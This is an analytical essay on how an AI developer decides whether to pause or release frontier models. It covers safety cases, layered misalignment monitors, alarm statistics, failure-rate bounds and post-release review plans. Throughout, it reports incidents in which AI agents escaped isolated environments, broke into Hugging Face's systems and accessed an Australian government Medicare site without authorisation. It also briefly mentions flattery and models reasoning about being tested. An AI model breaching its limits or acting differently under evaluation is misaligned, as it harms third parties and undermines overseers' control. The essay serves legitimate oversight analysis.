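OpenAI applies an even stricter rule to its most serious alerts. If monitoring detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary during training, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. According to OpenAI, those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A single failing result is therefore enough to require a pause unless it is disproved, and good results elsewhere do not offset it. The rule is practical partly because a false alarm interrupts one activity and does not delay a whole model. Monitoring itself is a greater burden, requiring roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

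OpenAI has also started to adopt safety cases. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

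By November, it required approval for much smaller pieces of work. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that researchers must link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job still has permission to run and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job can continue.

How much protection this gives depends on what the safety cases contain. Only six weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was building towards safety cases, so many of the approved ones may be much simpler than those for a railway or a power plant. A large research company also runs many jobs, and reviewers who approve hundreds of similar documents may stop reading them closely. OpenAI also leaves room for judgment in its reviews, saying that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision to move a model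 to the next stage.

### Should companies have this much discretion?

One argument for discretion is that the tests are too unreliable to follow mechanically. Astra may have got a perfect score on ExploitBench partly because it had seen the answers in training, and a fixed rule would have treated that score like any other. People who understand a test can notice such a flaw. They can also act on early signs, as OpenAI did on 7 August, without waiting for a model to cross a formal threshold. And if the decision depended on a single score, staff would have a strong reason to adjust the model or the test until the score was acceptable.

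The case against this discretion is that the people who use it work for a company that profits from releasing models. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that on the day OpenAI announced it could not rule out a Critical capability, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working to make Astra generally available because he did not think it was a good strategy to keep powerful models for "a chosen few". The company's leadership had therefore publicly stated the outcome it wanted before the tests were finished. This does not show that Altman would have ignored a bad result, and the eventual release was more restricted.

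The framework's wording makes it hard to tell whether such preferences affect the verdict. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that version 2 says almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". One person could consider a risk sufficiently minimised at 1 in 100, and another only at 1 in a million. The Michael Dukakis Institute adds that OpenAI both sets the Critical threshold and judges whether its models have reached it, but credits the company with disclosing facts about Astra that were against its own interest.

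OpenAI's rules also explicitly allow it to lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve less when people can get the same help elsewhere. But OpenAI itself would judge whether most of these conditions hold, while losing customers to a less careful rival.

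The most serious accusation comes from California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and accuses the company of a culture that puts growth before safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that commercial interests do not always win. It paused some training for two weeks in the summer and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September, after a model in training gained limited internet access.

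But the evidence in these cases was clear. OpenAI made the pauses after its models had escaped their restrictions, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests had found specific faults. Commercial pressure is more likely to affect a decision when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was with GPT-4o, where OpenAI gave users' ratings more weight than its testers' doubts. Outsiders can't count the other ambiguous cases that ended in a release, so they can't tell from the public record whether the charge against the company is true.

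Developers using their own discretion have also made mistakes with no obvious commercial motive. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. When developers choose safeguards based on how capable they think a model is, one misjudgment can remove several protections at once.

These errors suggest that companies should have more discretion to treat a model as dangerous than to clear it. A false alarm based on weak evidence wastes time and money, but further tests can correct it. Staff who want to clear a model after a failing result should have to meet conditions that the company wrote down beforehand. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works this way, but its decisions about capability levels and safeguards do not, because "holistic judgment" can change the verdict in either direction.

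OpenAI promises to disclose the reasons for its major releases. Outsiders could judge its decisions better if it also listed every model that crossed an indicative threshold and was then cleared, and every Safety Advisory Group recommendation that its leadership rejected. If outside experts who saw the same evidence would have flagged many of the cleared models, that would support the charge of bias. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are now getting access to OpenAI's internal models and data. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, but does not mention any of the four having a say in whether OpenAI releases a model.

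OpenAI wants shared rules partly because acting cautiously alone puts a company at a disadvantage. It says this happened when it paused, and that it did not know whether its competitors were applying similar standards. Under its proposal, which the Greek technology site InfoCom covers in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to exceed an agreed level of capability.

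A common limit would reduce this pressure, but only if outsiders could check who had reached it. OpenAI suggests basing the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and partly on other tests. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so nobody else can verify them. Its proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

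## Using deployment monitoring to reopen the decision

A company decides to release a system based on the evidence available at the time. Once people start using the system, the company can learn more in a week than its testers did in months, and some of what it learns may undermine the reasons for the release.

### Why use reveals failures that tests miss

An AI system runs in far more sessions during deployment than during testing. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in a million sessions. The chance of seeing this at least once in 10,000 test sessions is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. In ten million sessions of real use, the company should expect it to happen about ten times.

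Some failures are also hard to recognise until somebody acts on the system's output. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the model wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and lost the data.

Sheahan, of OpenAI, used AI models to find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The method can find kinds of failure that nobody had listed, but it would tend to miss those that please the user, like GPT-4o's flattery.

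Deployment monitoring can also show that a test was too pessimistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers, who would have expected such models to behave better in the tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests ranked the models fairly well even though their rates were wrong.

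### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose the company's monitor catches 90% of the ten dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then raises 9 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. An alarm multiplies the odds that a session is dangerous by 900, but that only takes them from one in a million to about 9 in 10,000.

More checks can remove most of the false alarms. In the table, each later check keeps 90% of the real events and 1% of the false alarms, and its errors are independent of the other checks' errors.

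| Stage | Real events left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| First review | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Second review | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

The company can now trust most of what reaches its staff, but almost three of the ten real events do not reach them.

OpenAI describes a layered system of this sort in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer checks a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms there to catch more of them. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent examines anything the reviewer finds suspicious. Frontier training runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the AI reviewer.

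OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the first layer doesn't flag. If two real events turned up in the sample, the company could estimate that the first layer had missed about 40. This sampling works for common failures but not for very rare ones. The monitor in the example missed one event in ten million sessions, and a 5% sample would have only a 5% chance of including it.

A monitor's test results can look better than its performance in use if problems are more common in the test set than in real traffic. Sheahan tested AI judges on such a set, measuring how well they found real problems and avoided false alarms. In real use, a smaller share of the same judges' flags would be right.

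### From an alarm to a flag

The company can decide how to respond to an alarm by comparing costs. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and restricting the agent costs 10,000. Only 0.09% of alarms are real, so restricting the agent after every alarm is worthwhile only if each real event would otherwise cause a loss of more than about 11 million units.

If the company reviews the alarm first and the review is reliable, it imposes the restriction only when the event is real. The average cost is then about 10 units per alarm, and the response is worthwhile if the loss is above about 11,000 units. One alarm is therefore enough to justify a review, even when it is far from enough to justify a flag. But if the event could do most of its damage before the review ends, the company may have to interrupt the session first.

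Whether one confirmed event justifies a flag depends on whether the company accepted any failures when it released the agent, as with a failed test run. If it accepted a mild fault up to once in a million sessions, one case in ten million sessions is well within the limit. For severe harm, one confirmed event should normally be enough to justify a flag, because the company can't wait for more cases to estimate a rate.

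### A school product with too many alarms

In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) show how false alarms can overwhelm a monitoring programme at MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools. The company uses AI models as automated evaluators, each of which looks for one fault, such as harmful content or excessive praise. The evaluators send suspected failures to analysts without blocking the replies, and the analysts decide whether the product needs to change.

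Over six months, the evaluators reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second AI model re-examined every reported failure and did not confirm 94% of them. Some of the unconfirmed failures may still have been real, since the second model also makes mistakes. In one case, a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to spend time establishing that the product itself had not got worse.

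MagicSchool made three changes to 21 evaluators. It ran many of them several times on each case and counted a failure only if every run failed (an all-must-fail rule). It also chose the AI model separately for each evaluator and rewrote most of the instructions so that only clear, important faults would count as failures.

| Result on 2,482 invented test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
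| Flags that people confirmed as real | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were real | 0.6% | 49% |

To check that the evaluators still caught serious failures, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 obvious ones, and the evaluators caught them all. The evaluator with the smallest set was tested on only 12 cases, so its true detection rate could be as low as about 74%.

A more important limitation is that every case was meant to be unambiguous, while 10 of the evaluators are now instructed to pass anything that is a matter of judgment. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators catch subtle failures. MagicSchool can probably accept this, because it also has separate real-time moderation and its evaluators mostly look for faults in teaching and writing. The same approach would be a poor choice for monitoring an agent that might hide what it is doing. MagicSchool records cases where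 the runs disagreed, and a company with a more dangerous system could do the same and have people check a sample.

### What silence proves

By the rule of three, ten million sessions without a failure put the failure rate below 3 in ten million. But a session counts towards this only if the monitor would have caught a failure in it. If *n* is the number of sessions, *c* the share that the monitor covers and *s* its sensitivity, the upper bound is about

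3 / (*n* × *c* × *s*).

If the monitor covers 60% of sessions and catches half of the failures in them, ten million sessions without an alert count as only three million, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to one in a million. This assumes that failures are as common in unmonitored sessions as in monitored ones. If the company doesn't monitor one type of use at all, a lack of alerts from other uses is little evidence about how often that type fails.

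The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI reports that before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on the internal cybersecurity evaluations where the incident began. The absence of alerts from those evaluations was therefore no evidence that the models were behaving well.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI has since widened its monitoring to cover every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run that involves a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company monitors most, but not all, work involving somewhat weaker models.

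Sensitivity is harder to establish than coverage, because a detection rate measured on planted failures applies only to similar failures. Monitoring could miss nearly all failures of a kind that nobody has imagined. A period with no detected failures is also evidence only about the version, tools and users that the company observed. For example, six months without a detected failure in an agent that can't send email are poor evidence about what it will do with an email account.

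### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

The company can still estimate how often unfamiliar failures will appear. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't yet seen. The Good–Turing estimator, published in 1953, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals caught. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably others the biologists haven't seen.

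Suppose the company has examined 10,000 sessions and found 12 kinds of failure, 5 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. The company should therefore expect about 500 of the next million sessions to contain a kind of failure that was not in the first 10,000.

The company will want to check this estimate repeatedly and stop testing once it is low enough. But an ordinary 95% bound is reliable only if the company decides beforehand when to calculate it. If it checks after every session and stops at the first good figure, it will tend to stop after a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an "anytime-valid" bound, whose guarantee holds however often the company checks and whenever it stops.

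Their method resembles a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that new kinds of failure occur in fewer than a share *u* of sessions. After each session, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + *λ*(*u* − *x*),

where *x* is 1 if the session contains a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the size of the bet. If the true probability is *u* or higher, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. If the gambler does reach 20 units, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below *u*.

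With *u* at 0.1% and *λ* at 1, this takes about 3,000 sessions without a new kind of failure, the same as under the rule of three. But a single new kind would wipe out 99.9% of the gambler's money. With *λ* at 0.5, it takes about 6,000 sessions, and each new kind adds only about 1,400. Li and colleagues spread the money over many bet sizes and starting times, so that an early burst of new failures does not spoil the result. On records of real coding sessions, their bound was lower than a Good–Turing bound designed for a single look at the data, even though theirs allows repeated looks.

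The method also extends to cases where the tasks tested differ in a known way from those in use, and where a cheap AI judge replaces some human labels. The basic version assumes that sessions are independent and that the mix of tasks stays the same, which may not hold after release. Attackers, for example, change their methods when the old ones stop working. The bound covers only how often new kinds of failure occur, not how bad they are, so a 0.05% chance could refer to harmless formatting errors or to an attack on a hospital.

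### How long detection took in 2026

The harm a failure does often depends on how long it continues. If an agent handles ten million sessions a day and fails once in a million, a company that detects and stops the problem in 15 minutes will probably see no further cases. If the company takes 54 days, there will be about 540.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates for that case. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet when it should not have. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage, but those leading the response did not know how significant the earlier activity was, and the evaluations resumed. The models began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its models to the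 attack the next day.

According to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI accepted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". People had seen the signals, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene.

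Those figures make the replay look like stronger evidence than it is. OpenAI ran it itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. The company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the system may do worse on an unfamiliar one. A replay also can't show whether staff would have acted on the alert.

An incident in September is better evidence than a replay because the monitors caught it live. When a model in training reached the internet, they raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today reports that the training run was still under way, so the team could investigate as it happened. This is only one case, and the monitors may have missed others.

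The third case was much slower. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a government website for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the events from documents presented to Australia's parliament. OpenAI had recorded the access by 12 August, during a review of past activity, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September.

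| Case | Time to detection | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as it happened | 8 days from the start of the breach to the security alert | 1 day to make the connection with Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face, replayed | About 30 minutes from leaving the isolated environment | Not tested |
| September incident | Within 15 minutes | 3 minutes until a person began the review |
| Medicare website | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days until OpenAI told the government |

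Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the access. If neither side notices an event when it happens, only a later search of the records can find it, so companies have good reason to keep those records and search them again whenever their monitors improve.

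### A procedure fixed before release

Before it releases the system, the company needs to write down what would reopen its decision. After an incident, the people deciding will have customers and a reputation to protect, and they may be tempted to raise the threshold for reopening it. OpenAI reviews a model before each new stage of use, but a failure can appear long after the last review.

For the invented agent, the plan might look like this:

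| What monitoring finds | Response | Restriction during the review | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm about a severe act, such as using a password without permission | A person reviews it the same day | Stop that session | None yet |
| One confirmed severe act | Flag the agent and reopen the decision | Block all server logins | Office tasks, with found passwords and vague instructions added |
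| A mild fault above its limit | Reopen the decision at the monthly review | Limit the affected function if necessary | The test for that fault, with more runs |
| A new kind of failure | Decide within a week how severe it could be | Match the worst plausible harm | Every test that should have caught it |
| A monitor that was switched off or missed a planted failure | Stop counting its silence as evidence | Limit any use that it failed to cover | The repaired monitor, on stored records |

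Reports from users and outside companies, and early signs like those OpenAI's team saw in May, should also count as alarms. The plan has to name one person who receives them all and can order a restriction. Otherwise, one team may again have information that another team needs but hasn't received.

The monthly review has to allow for repeated looks at the data. Suppose the agent has ten million sessions a month, the limit for a mild fault is one in a million, and the monitor catches 90% of cases. An agent exactly at the limit would produce about 9 confirmed cases a month. With a trigger of 15 cases, this agent would have a 4% chance of reaching the trigger in any one month, but about a 40% chance of reaching it at least once over 12 monthly reviews.

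With a trigger of 19, the chance over a year falls to about 3%, but detection is slower. An agent that fails at twice the limit would reach 15 in 79% of months but 19 in only 44%, though it would have an 82% chance of reaching 19 within three months. That delay is acceptable for occasional rudeness but not for a severe act, so one confirmed severe act is enough to reopen the decision.

A restriction should be narrow enough that staff are willing to use it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code.

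Which tests the company has to repeat depends on why they missed the failure. If the event shows that the model has an ability the capability probe didn't find, the company needs to redo every probe that used the same software. If the office tasks never included the situation, adding it may be enough. OpenAI often turns a failure it finds into a fixed test for later models. The company should also test new variations of the event, since a model trained on the original case might pass it but fail the variations.

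The company should lift the restriction only after the agent passes the repeated tests and somebody has recorded an explanation or a fix. A month without alarms is not enough, because an agent that can't log into any server will never set off a login alarm.
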